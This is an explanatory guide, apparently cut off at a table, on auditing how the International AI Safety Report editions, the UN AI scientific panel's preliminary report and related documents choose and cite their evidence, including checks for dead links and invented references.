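# How to audit the evidence behind major AI risk assessment reports

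## The reports and the questions an audit asks

An AI risk assessment report summarises, for readers in government, published evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well safeguards work. Its writers mostly select other people's studies and describe the findings, rather than run experiments for the report. Evidence selection means all the decisions, stated or not, to include a study or leave it out. An auditor reviews those decisions from outside, often with little more than the report's text and reference list.

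### Who commissioned and wrote the reports

The longest-running series began at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. The series covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and makes no policy recommendations.

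Two shorter Key Updates supplemented the International AI Safety Report (2025) in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and the risks that follow from them. Bengio wrote in it that the updates were needed because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. The second covered risk management. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, published on 3 February 2026.

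The interim edition credits 75 experts, the first full edition 96 and the second over 100, but those totals include senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The writing team is much smaller, with a little over 30 people in 2026, and Clare and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback. An auditor who wants to know who chose the studies should look first at the writing team.

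Reviewers also matter. Those who commented on the 2026 draft included civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government says that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the 2025 edition, and also that the writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. These statements can both be true, but a reviewer's comment is an obvious way for a citation to enter a draft, and nobody can tell from the finished reference list which citations were added that way.

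The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a United Nations body that the General Assembly created by resolution in 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They first met in March and had about three months to produce a *Preliminary Report*, working through one three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind. The panel covers more ground than Bengio's series, including the benefits of AI, human rights, culture and child safety, but its founding resolution bars it from covering military uses. When the United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, it promised a first comprehensive one in 2027. The web page for the *Preliminary Report* links the next annual report to a meeting in New York in May of that year.

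*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has a narrower purpose, which is to set out which research problems deserve money and attention first. Oskar Galeev was the third lead writer. Singapore organised the meeting behind it in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the leading AI companies. Its writers describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report.

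National bodies also publish assessments. The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, is based largely on the institute's own tests of AI models. An audit of such a report would have to start from the test records, and a reference list would help less.

Several people are involved in more than one of these reports. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 safety report. Hoda Heidari helped write that edition and now sits on the UN panel. Amandeep Singh Gill represented the UN on the safety report's advisory panel and coordinates the secretariat of the UN panel. The field is small and the overlap is not improper, but it means the three reports don't provide three independent opinions when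 they agree.

| Report | Published | Reference list |
|---|---|---|
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (interim) | May 2024 | 861 numbered entries |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | January 2025 | 1,366 numbered entries |
| Clare and colleagues, second full edition | February 2026 | 1,451 numbered entries |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | July 2026 | 386 numbered entries, some of them repeats |
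| Casper and Mindermann | July 2026 | Two lists, one for the main report and one for its companion on AI agents |

These counts are rougher than they look. The 2026 safety report has a longer list than the 2025 edition even though it dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright as topics. The UN list has fewer than 386 distinct works because one volume of OECD school test results takes up entries 188, 190 and 191, and a Council of Europe guidance note appears four times.

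### Narrative and systematic reviews

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether chatbots help people judge when to see a doctor. It could ask three specialists to write a narrative review, in which they choose the dozen studies they find most telling and report no search. Or it could ask a team for a systematic review, in which the team fixes the question and the rules first, searches named databases, finds (say) 600 records and accounts for each of the 588 it drops. The two reviews might cite the same twelve studies. But if somebody then produced a thirteenth study with the opposite result, readers of the systematic review could find out whether the team had missed it or excluded it, and why, while readers of the narrative review would have to ask the specialists.

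A systematic review usually runs in this order:

1. Frame a question narrow enough to answer.
2. Write a protocol with the search terms and inclusion rules, and make it public before searching.
3. Search the named databases and record the date and the exact terms.
4. Remove duplicate records.
5. Screen titles and abstracts, then full texts, against the inclusion rules, ideally with two people working separately.
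6. Extract the same information from every study that passes.
7. Judge each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design or reporting skewed the result.
8. Combine the findings, with statistics if the studies are alike enough and in words if they are not.
9. Report all of it, including how many records fell out at each stage and why.

AI researchers do carry out such reviews. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how developers should report tests of AI models, includes one that screened titles and abstracts, removed three duplicates and ended with 52 papers. Step seven was difficult because most of the 52 were frameworks, guidance documents, position papers and regulatory texts, and the standard tools for judging bias apply to empirical studies. So readers can learn from a careful search how a source was included, but may still learn little about how good it is.

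The big AI reports look much more like narrative reviews. Clare and colleagues describe a process of drafting, outside comment and revision, with no literature search. The UN panel's reference list includes work by at least five of its own members: Bengio, Mark Coeckelbergh, Sonia Livingstone, Bilal Mateen and Bernhard Schölkopf. This is to be expected when experts write from what they know, and it is not evidence of bad faith. There is also a decent case for the method, because a specialist can spot a flawed or outdated study that a screening rule would let through, and "what can general-purpose AI do?" is far too broad a question for the first step of a systematic review. But outsiders have to take the selection on trust.

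Sources also differ in who checked them before publication. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other researchers in the field, who may ask for changes or advise against publishing. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, most often on the online archive arXiv. Grey literature is material published outside journals and conference proceedings, such as government papers, institute reports, blog posts, and the system cards in which AI companies describe a new model and their tests of it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* states that some of its sources had not been peer reviewed, because the field develops so fast.

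The same study can fall into more than one of these categories. Entry 195 in the UN list is a 2025 journal article on how generative AI can harm learning. Entry 356 is a 2024 working paper with nearly the same title and the same six authors, very likely an earlier version. Counting each entry separately would give one reviewed and one unreviewed source for what is probably one study.

Peer reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so peer review doesn't amount to replication. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot check of ten papers on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to disprove its central claim. The sample is very small, and the full study is to cover at least 30 papers.

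### The evidence dilemma

Both large reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Clare and colleagues write that governments that act early may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the danger of waiting, since the evidence may come too late to act on. The panel calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and points to harder tests, methods for inspecting the inside of a model, and monitoring after release.

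The dilemma also applies to the reports themselves. The first full International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before its publication the following month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of earlier systems in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were finished. The 2026 edition draws on evidence from before December 2025, so even its newest sources are now about a year old.

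Evidence selection matters more when there is little evidence. A report can omit several of a hundred good trials that agree and still reach the same conclusion, but when only two studies exist, the choice between them nearly determines the finding. Clare and colleagues deliberately concentrate on the questions that scientists understand least, and for some of those risks the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

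For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites American data showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Seeing only one of these studies would leave a labour minister either alarmed or reassured, so the panel is right to cite both. It attributes the difference to national institutions, but that explanation is less secure than the findings. The American figure is for young workers and the panel gives no age range for the Danish one, so the two studies may have measured different groups.

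Governments also treat these reports as common ground. UN officials presented the Preliminary Report as a "common scientific starting point" for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A shared starting point helps delegations debate what to do without first arguing about the facts. But if the report leaves out a study, every delegation starts without it, and few could notice the omission. The panel itself says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

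### The five questions

1. By what rule did the writers choose their sources? The answer may be a full search protocol, a list of quality criteria like the one in the interim safety report, or nothing in writing at all.

2. What kinds of source are they? An auditor sorts the list by peer review, type of publication and who produced the work. Company documents may be unavoidable on some topics. The UN panel observes that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

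3. What is missing? A coverage gap is relevant evidence within a report's stated scope that the report does not cite. Scope comes first, so the absence of copyright studies from the 2026 safety report is no gap. The auditor also has to separate studies the writers missed from studies nobody has done. The UN panel says that research on the impacts of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and no search can fix that.

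4. How far do the reports share sources? Overlap is the extent to which two or more reports cite the same studies. Some of the borrowing is direct: entry 229 in the UN list is the first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report. If one summary relies on another, their agreement counts for less.

5. Do the sources support the claims? Answering this means opening the cited works and comparing them with the sentences that cite them. Problems can appear even earlier. Entries 345 and 346 in the UN list, both on language technology for African healthcare, give different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them contains an error.

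As of December 2026, no published audit appears to answer all five questions for any of these reports. The closest work examines other kinds of document. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines whether academic papers that test AI in applied fields make claims about AI capabilities that fit the model versions and methods they used. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines the references in 50 survey papers on language models. Its first version reported that 17.0% of the citations led to nothing online. The later version corrects this and explains how an automated audit can go wrong. When software reads references from a PDF, a lost space can make a genuine identifier look invented, and a fragment of a table can look like a citation to a nonexistent work.

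## Reading what a report says about choosing its sources

The auditor first collects everything the writers disclose about how they chose their evidence. The auditor copies out each relevant sentence with its page number and edition, since the wording changes between editions. The lack of a statement also matters, but the auditor can't judge it before checking everywhere one could appear.

### Finding the statements

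Reports rarely have a methods chapter that explains how they chose their sources. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* has a chapter called "Methodology to assess and understand general-purpose AI systems", but it covers how researchers test AI models. In the 2026 edition, the relevant details are scattered. Clare and colleagues describe the review process on p. 9, give a cut-off date on p. 14 and explain how they mark company papers in a note above the first reference on p. 157. They credit one person with quality control and formatting of citations in the acknowledgements on p. 4.

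After reading the front and end matter, the auditor should search the full text, because a chapter may contain a rule for choosing sources on a single topic. Useful search terms include "search", "database", "screened", "inclusion", "criteria", "peer-reviewed", "published before" and the names of the major literature indexes. Most hits will be irrelevant. In the UN report, for example, a search for "screening" finds a sentence on p. 9 about AI-assisted literature screening, which may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is citing a result about other researchers' work, but a hurried auditor could mistake it for a description of the panel's own methods.

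An auditor can sort the sentences by what they commit the writers to. "Published before December 2025" is a rule that anyone can check against the reference list. Yoshua Bengio's foreword to the 2026 edition calls it "the most rigorous assessment" available, which is a claim about quality that an auditor can't check. Disclaimers about whose views a report represents seldom concern its sources.

It is easy to miss statements that a report's writers helped create some of its source material. The 2026 edition, for example, includes forecasts that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the OECD. This material did not come from the existing literature, so even a perfect search protocol would not account for it. An auditor should list it separately and ask who decided to commission it.

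### Ten items to look for

The checklist below follows the steps of a systematic review.

1. Do the writers state the question that the sources are meant to answer?
2. Do they name the databases or websites they searched?
3. Do they give the search terms?
4. Do they give the earliest and latest publication dates they accepted?
5. Do they say which languages they covered?
6. Do they state what a source needed in order to get in?
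7. Do they say who decided on each source, and whether two people decided separately?
8. Do they rate the quality of each source and publish the ratings?
9. Do they list the studies they considered and rejected?
10. Do they release the references as a file that a computer can read?

In the table, "yes" means the writers answer the question in full, and "partly" means they answer some of it. "Not found" means the answer is not on the pages listed in the bottom row, where a reader would expect it.

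| Item | *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) | International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | Clare and colleagues (February 2026) | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Partly, p. 9 | Yes, p. 10 | Yes, p. 15 | Partly, p. 56 |
| 2. Databases | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 3. Search terms | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
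| 4. Dates | Not found | Partly, pp. 25–26 | Partly, p. 14 | Not found |
| 5. Languages | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 6. Inclusion rules | Partly, p. 15 | Partly, pp. 25–26 | Not found | Not found |
| 7. Who decided | Partly, p. 9 | Partly, p. 10 | Partly, p. 9 | Partly, p. 6 |
| 8. Quality ratings | Partly, p. 15 | Partly, pp. 25–26 | Not found | Not found |
| 9. Rejected studies | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
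| 10. Reference data | Partly, p. 91 | Partly, p. 230 | Partly, p. 157 | Partly, p. 47 |
| Pages behind "not found" | 7–17 | 8–28 | 4–15, 146, 157 | 6–13, 45–46, 56–58 |

Some of these scores are generous. All four reports get a "partly" for item 7 because they state that the writers or the panel had full discretion over the content. This shows who was responsible, but not who accepted or rejected any given study. The "partly" for item 10 is for a printed reference list. The two older editions get their marks on items 6 and 8 for the same short passage.

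Even so, it is fairly clear that the January 2025 edition discloses the most about source selection and the 2026 edition discloses the least, except on dates. The 2026 edition does explain its review process in more detail.

An auditor should distinguish "not found" from "no", which is a stronger finding. The contents page of the 2026 edition shows no methods chapter or appendix, but a rule for choosing sources on one topic could be anywhere in the about 130 pages of chapters between the introduction and the conclusion. The keyword search has to cover those pages before anyone writes "no" in that column.

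The reference lists show that the writers accepted some sources in languages other than English. The UN list contains Russian-language posts about the GigaChat and YandexGPT models and a French ministry's page on mental health, and the 2026 safety report cites ByteDance's Chinese-language page for its Doubao model. The lists don't show whether anyone searched for such sources.

The Singapore report is missing from the table because the checklist fits it badly. Casper and Mindermann worked from an expert meeting, and their companion report on AI agents draws on input from leading developers. The choice of participants probably shaped those documents most, so an auditor would do better to ask how the organisers made that choice.

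### The six quality criteria

The 2024 interim report comes closest in the series to stating a rule for selecting sources. It commits to "citing only high-quality sources" and lists six criteria. An auditor can test each criterion by asking whether two people working separately would reach the same answer.

1. The source is an original contribution that advances the field. Two readers could mostly agree on whether a paper reports new work. They would agree less often on whether it advances the field, and a good literature survey might fail for want of originality.

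2. Its authors engage comprehensively with the existing literature, cite others where appropriate and interpret them accurately. This is really three tests. To apply the last one properly, a reader would have to open the cited works too.

3. Its authors discuss possible objections in good faith. Anyone can see whether a paper contains objections, but good faith is a judgement about motive.

4. Its authors describe their methods clearly and discuss the choice of methods critically. The first half is workable for an experiment. It is less obvious what it demands of a statute or a philosophical argument.

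5. Its authors clearly highlight the limitations of their methods. This is the easiest to apply, since two readers can look for a passage on limitations and will nearly always agree on whether there is one.

6. The source has been influential in the scientific community. Citation counts could decide this if the writers had named a database, a threshold and a date for the count. They named none of them.

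So one criterion out of six, and perhaps half of another, would work as written. A bigger problem is that the writers don't explain how the six combine. They introduce the list with the word "include", which leaves room for criteria they don't mention, and they don't say how many a source must meet. For example, a careful preprint that appeared three weeks before the writers finished might describe its methods and admit its limits but have no citations yet. A reader who requires all six criteria would reject it for lack of influence, while a reader who requires most of them would accept it, and both readings fit the text.

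The influence criterion is also hard to reconcile with the writers' reason for using unreviewed work, which is that the field moves fast. New papers have had little time to become influential, so applying the criterion strictly would favour older work and groups that were already well known.

An auditor can test the criteria by giving two people the same 50 references and comparing their verdicts. The raw percentage of agreement will make the criteria look more reliable than they are. If each person accepts 90% of the sources at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint acceptances plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint rejections). The sample should therefore include sources that look likely to fail. One candidate is entry 77 in the interim report, which is cited for the statement that OpenAI's systems were "reportedly estimated" to cost $700,000 a day to run in April 2023. That wording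 suggests a second-hand estimate, and its source seems unlikely to pass all six tests.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report kept the commitment to high-quality sources and all six items almost word for word, but made one important change by calling the items "indicators" instead of "criteria". A criterion sounds like something a source has to meet, while an indicator is only a sign of quality to weigh with others. The new word probably describes what the writers did more honestly, since no team could have run six such tests on 1,366 references. But it also makes the commitment harder to break, and therefore harder to audit.

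The earlier introductions have the commitment, the list and a warning that not all the sources were peer-reviewed. In 2026, Clare and colleagues instead have one sentence about "a broad range" of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence. Their nearby warning that the evidence is uneven helps a reader judge how strong it is, but doesn't explain why they included these 1,451 references and not others.

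The introduction gives no reason for the change. The writers may have found that nobody could apply the list, or cut it for space. An auditor shouldn't assume that standards fell, because the writers may have kept using the same six items without printing them.

### Cut-off dates

A cut-off date is the easiest rule to check in these reports. It also means the writers can't fairly be blamed for missing studies that came out later. The interim report gives no date in its introduction. The next edition gives 5 December 2024, and the 2026 edition covers evidence "published before December 2025".

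The 2026 rule has at least one exception. Reference 12 is the technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, and its arXiv identifier dates it to December 2025. The report cites it as an example in a table of AI systems, so no conclusion about risk depends on it, but it shows that at least one reference got in late and nobody removed it. An auditor should run the same check on the whole list, which takes minutes for arXiv papers because the identifier begins with the year and month.

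The 2025 edition handled late evidence better. Bengio's note on o3, which also mentions DeepSeek's January 2025 model, R1, has its own heading, so readers can see which evidence came late and who added it.

"Published" also needs a definition. If a paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in a journal in January 2026, whether it meets the rule depends on which date counts as publication. Auditors have to choose one definition, write it down and apply it throughout.

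In the UN report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises only "the best available evidence at the time of publication". An auditor can roughly estimate from the reference list when the members stopped adding to it. The list includes an Associated Press story dated 1 June 2026, and the report came out on 1 July. That is impressively current, but without a stated cutoff date, an auditor can't tell whether the panel overlooked a study from mid-June or had already closed the list.

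### What the 2026 review could correct

The 2026 edition had two rounds of review. Subject-matter experts from outside the team first read early drafts. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then reviewed a consolidated draft. The writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and chair considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", as Clare and colleagues put it. The people who had chosen the sources therefore also made the final decisions about them.

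The acknowledgements in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report list 30 civil society organisations, 18 reviewers from industry and about 70 "informal reviewers", who presumably include many of the early readers. The short updates between editions received far less review. The first Key Update thanks five people by name for comments, and all five are also listed as informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

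Review on this scale is good at catching faults that a specialist would notice, such as a misdescribed experiment, reliance on a test that newer models have made obsolete, or the omission of a study well known in the field. The first round matters most because writers can still change the argument of an early draft, while a late comment on a consolidated draft is more likely to produce an extra citation.

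But reviewers see only the draft. Suppose the writer of a section on jobs knows six relevant studies, cites four, forgets the fifth, and rejects the sixth because its comparison group is poor, without noting that decision in the draft. An economist who reviews the draft may remember the fifth study and ask for it. The economist may also ask for the sixth, unaware that the writer had a reason to leave it out, or may not know that study exists.

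Reviewers also tend to know their own work best. Among the first 70 references in the 2026 list, entries 52, 55, 66 and 67 all have at least one informal reviewer among their authors: Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, Stella Biderman, Jean-Stanislas Denain, and Merlin Stein. This is weak evidence of anything. Organisers choose reviewers because they have published on the subject, and their papers may have been in the draft before they saw it. An auditor could separate the two explanations by comparing the draft with the final list, or by reading the comments, but Clare and colleagues published neither with the report. (The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, publishes its review comments along with the authors' replies.)

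Another reason to doubt that review balances a reference list is that reviewers can easily ask for an addition, but have to argue that a source is wrong to get it removed. So review probably makes lists longer more than it makes them fairer. The list grew between the two full editions even though the scope narrowed, which fits that guess but doesn't prove it.

### The UN panel's account

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its process in a few lines on p. 56. It gives the number of meetings and describes "scientific exchange and collective analysis" among its members. It mentions no outside reviewers, and it says the report prepares for wider consultation with external experts. The 2026 safety report, by contrast, went through two rounds of outside comment before publication.

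The staff list on p. 58 includes three people from the United Nations University who gave editing and drafting support. According to a footnote, they answered to the panel on matters of substance. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, three of them from UNESCO, but the page doesn't describe what they did. They may only have taken notes, but the panel cites several UNESCO publications, so it would be worth asking whether rapporteurs could suggest sources.

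In the reference list, a paper on automated materials discovery appears as entries 115 and 178, and a review of digital farming as entries 100 and 179. In each pair, the first entry lists every author and the second shortens the list with dots. This would make sense if separate groups drafted separate chapters and somebody combined their references at the end. If so, the groups may have chosen their sources in different ways.

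In the disclaimer on p. 6, the panel writes that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member need endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" must be a slip for "unanimous". The wording is reasonable for 40 people with three months to write, but it applies to the findings. The members could agree that AI is changing the labour market without having agreed on which labour studies to read. The panel also doesn't say there who disagreed or about what, although it describes its mandate as documenting disagreement as well as consensus. The 2024 interim report at least had a separate "Differing views" heading in its table of contents.

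On p. 45 the panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the misuse of biology and chemistry, and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Such candour is valuable, but a claim that evidence is thin is only as reliable as the literature search behind it. The panel writes that evidence on how well governance instruments work "remains thin", but readers cannot tell how thorough the search was.

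The panel states that it has "inventoried" governance instruments at the corporate, national and international levels. Elsewhere it counts over 40 types, citing a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An inventory requires some rule for what to include. Auditors could ask the panel to publish any list of its own, which would give outsiders a first look at how its members select material.

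The next steps on p. 46 don't include a search protocol or published criteria. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans consultations and short briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and says it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Its web page describes similar plans. Governments may therefore influence which topics the panel covers, so an auditor of the 2027 report should record who asked for each topic before looking at the sources.

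### Telling three findings apart

An auditor who searches a whole report and finds no rule for selecting sources can't conclude that the writers had none. They may have worked from a detailed internal guide that they didn't publish.

To conclude that no rule existed, an auditor needs testimony, such as a writer confirming that each section author cited what seemed best. To conclude that a rule existed but stayed private, the auditor needs either the rule itself or a credible account of it. The 2026 edition gives some reason to suspect private guidance, since somebody had to decide which of its 1,451 references to mark as company work and somebody else checked the citations. But those tasks come after the sources are chosen, and a team could do both without any rule about what to cite.

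The six criteria of 2024 and 2025 are a different case. The writers published a rule, but two careful people could apply it and end up with different lists of sources. An auditor can check this without inside information by having two coders apply the criteria to the same sample of sources.

So far, an auditor can say only that the 2026 safety report and the UN report state no rule for including a source in the pages describing how the writers worked. To learn more, the auditor has to ask for any written guidance to section authors, any list of sources that reviewers proposed, and the date on which the team stopped adding references. The 2025 edition of the safety report lists its scientific lead as the contact for questions about content, and the 2026 edition gives the secretariat's email address. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published all three editions and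 is subject to freedom of information law, so an auditor can also formally request documents the department holds. The UN is not bound by any such law, so an auditor of its report depends on the panel's goodwill.

What the auditor should recommend depends on this distinction. If the writers had no rule for choosing sources, they need to agree on one before the next edition, which means months of work and some argument. If they had a rule but kept it private, they could publish it immediately. If the rule is public but too vague, somebody has to rewrite it with thresholds and test it on real sources, which would be a modest job for a list of six.

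## Turning a reference list into data

To measure anything about a report's sources, an auditor needs a table with one row per source. Clare and colleagues print their sources as a numbered list that fills about 60 pages of a PDF. They supply a BibTeX record, which reference software can read, for the report itself but not for the works it cites. The auditor should therefore start by asking the secretariat for the list as a file. Somebody on the team very probably has one, and using it would prevent most of the errors described below.

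### Extracting and matching the references

Without that file, software has to read the PDF. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe extracted references from 17,842 papers at computational linguistics conferences. They tried GROBID, a free program that splits a reference into fields such as author, title and year, but it often lost everything after the first page of a reference list. From some papers with 50 references, it recovered about ten. They got better results by first using MinerU, a text-recognition program, to cut out each reference. The same loss could happen with a 60-page list, but the references are numbered, so it is easy to check that the finished table has 1,451 rows, with no gaps or repeats.

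The extracted text then needs repair. A line break splits the DOI (a permanent code for a publication) of reference 1397, so a program may read only the first half. Reference 160 has stray apostrophes in its authors' names where Spanish accents should be. References 1437 and 1440 have no year. The auditor should keep the original text in its own column, so others can see every correction, and use another column for the asterisk that marks company work.

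Next, each row needs an identifier: a DOI if there is one, otherwise an arXiv number, otherwise a web address. Overton, a database of policy documents, automates part of this. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), it extracts details such as the title and year from a document's references and searches for them in Crossref, a large registry of DOIs. This works well for journal articles, but arXiv's DOIs come from a different registry, and company system cards usually have none. An auditor who relied on Crossref alone would therefore make an AI report look more academic than it is.

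Identifiers also help find duplicates, but not all of them. References 57 and 104 are the preprint and journal version of one audit of AI training data by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They have different identifiers and slightly different titles, so the auditor has to compare authors and the main words of each title to match them. References 177 and 1448 are harder to classify, because the first is Stanford's whole AI Index report for 2025 and the second is its chapter on the economy. A sensible rule would merge two versions of the same work but keep a chapter separate from the full report, with a note linking them. Either way, the table should keep the original reference numbers so readers can find the entries.

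### Dead links and invented references

A dead link usually means that a real page has moved. The auditor opens each address, records the date and the result, and looks for a saved copy in the Internet Archive. A page can also change while its link still works. References 203 and 210, for example, lead to databases of AI models and data centres run by the research institute Epoch AI. A reader who opens them today may not see the figures that the writers saw in 2025, so the auditor should save a dated copy of every page.

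Language models can produce convincing references to works that don't exist, and some of these have reached official documents. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, describes three cases between May 2025 and April 2026: a White House health report, a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a draft national AI policy in South Africa. By one count, 26 of the EU report's 492 footnotes were incorrect. South Africa withdrew its draft, in which at least six of 67 sources were invented. Scroll.in traces that count to a letter from the civil rights group Article One.

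The best estimate of invented references in research papers comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large indexes, and finally in Google Scholar, and measured how far the share they couldn't find had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the rise was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal papers of PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. If the trend held through December, those four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates a rate for a whole archive and can't show that any particular reference is false.

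Checks before publication miss most nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past the moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the suspect references were still there. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit such references, but research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that it may be impossible to police at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). arXiv's scientific director also requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026). The ban came too late to affect the preprints in the 2026 safety report.

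Studies that examine individual references find lower rates, and they show how easily an automated check raises false alarms. Sakai and colleagues flagged a reference when no title in their databases was at least 90% similar to it. They flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers and checked them by hand. Only 295 of those papers contained an invented reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Flags were correct about 5% of the time in papers with one flagged reference and 77% of the time in papers with four or more.

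At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference the team covered, 154 papers, or 3.7%, contained at least one invented reference. That is a share of papers, so it isn't directly comparable to the much lower rates for archives. If each of the 154 papers contained just one invented reference, about 0.09% of references would be invented. The true figure is probably higher, because the team stopped checking a paper once it had found one and considered only references that mention arXiv or conferences in that field.

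*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the re-examined audit of 50 survey papers, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 scholarly references (0.14%) once its author read the references from source files. Nine of the 13 were "chimeric", meaning they combined details of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct arXiv number of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, with invented authors and extra words in the title, so a program that only checks whether the number exists would accept it. The first automated pass flagged 49 suspects, including only five of the 13.

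*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, which found the reverse problem, invented titles attached to the identifiers of unrelated papers. One article on surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30. In the survey papers, too, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. An auditor who finds one invented reference in a report should therefore check the rest of that section closely, since the same writer may have added others in the same way.

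None of these figures is evidence about the AI risk assessment reports. Without a published audit of the 2026 safety report's list, outsiders don't know whether it contains an invented reference. To find out, an auditor could adapt the procedure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*:

1. If the entry has a DOI, look up the title registered for it and compare that with the printed title.
2. If it has an arXiv number, compare the printed title with the titles of the first and latest versions, because authors sometimes rename papers.
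3. If neither step confirms the work, search for the title in Crossref and in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly publications.
4. Compare the authors, even when the title or number matches.
5. Have a person investigate every entry that is still in doubt, using publishers' websites and an ordinary web search.
6. Record one outcome for each entry, and keep "not found" separate from "not checked", which covers searches that failed or websites that refused automated requests.

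Reference 105 in the 2026 list shows why the fifth step matters. Its link contains a code beginning with 10.5555. The Association for Computing Machinery displays such codes as DOIs but never registers them, so the link can't work. But the paper is real and appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2024. Automated searches will also fail for many company and institute documents, because scholarly indexes often omit them, so somebody has to check those at the publisher's site.

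### Counting sources or counting citations

The table so far describes only the reference list. To learn how the writers used each source, the auditor has to record every passage that cites it, with the page, section and sentence, and note whether the passage is in the main text, a table or a footnote. Software can search for the citation numbers if it also expands ranges such as 40–44. Because references are numbered in order of first appearance, a break in the sequence of first citations probably means that the software missed one.

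An auditor can then count either sources or citations. Suppose a chapter cites ten sources, three of them company documents. It cites one of the three, a system card, six times and every other source once. Company documents make up 30% of the sources (three of ten) but 53% of the citations (eight of 15). The share of sources describes what the writers collected, and the share of citations comes closer to measuring how much they relied on company documents.

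Repetition of this kind is common. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that literature reports written by an AI tool cited roughly 20 to 40 works in about 2,400 words, and cited a few of them repeatedly. But citation counts can mislead too, because eight references after one uncontroversial sentence add eight times as much to the total as the single study behind a disputed finding. So an auditor should count each source once when describing the list, count every citation when measuring reliance, and publish both counts.

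### Three blocks of fifty

An auditor who coded only the first fifty references in the 2026 safety report would get a badly distorted picture of the full list. The table below classifies two blocks of fifty references by the outlet printed in each. The bottom row counts asterisks, which Clare and colleagues use to mark papers that an AI company published or that have more than half their authors at such companies. The count includes all asterisks as printed, although a few look doubtful.

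| | References 1–50 | References 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | 20 | 21 |
| bioRxiv preprints | 2 | 0 |
| Journals, proceedings and books | 11 | 16 |
| Company documents | 16 | 6 |
| Institute or government reports and posts | 1 | 7 |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** |
| Marked with an asterisk | 33 | 18 |

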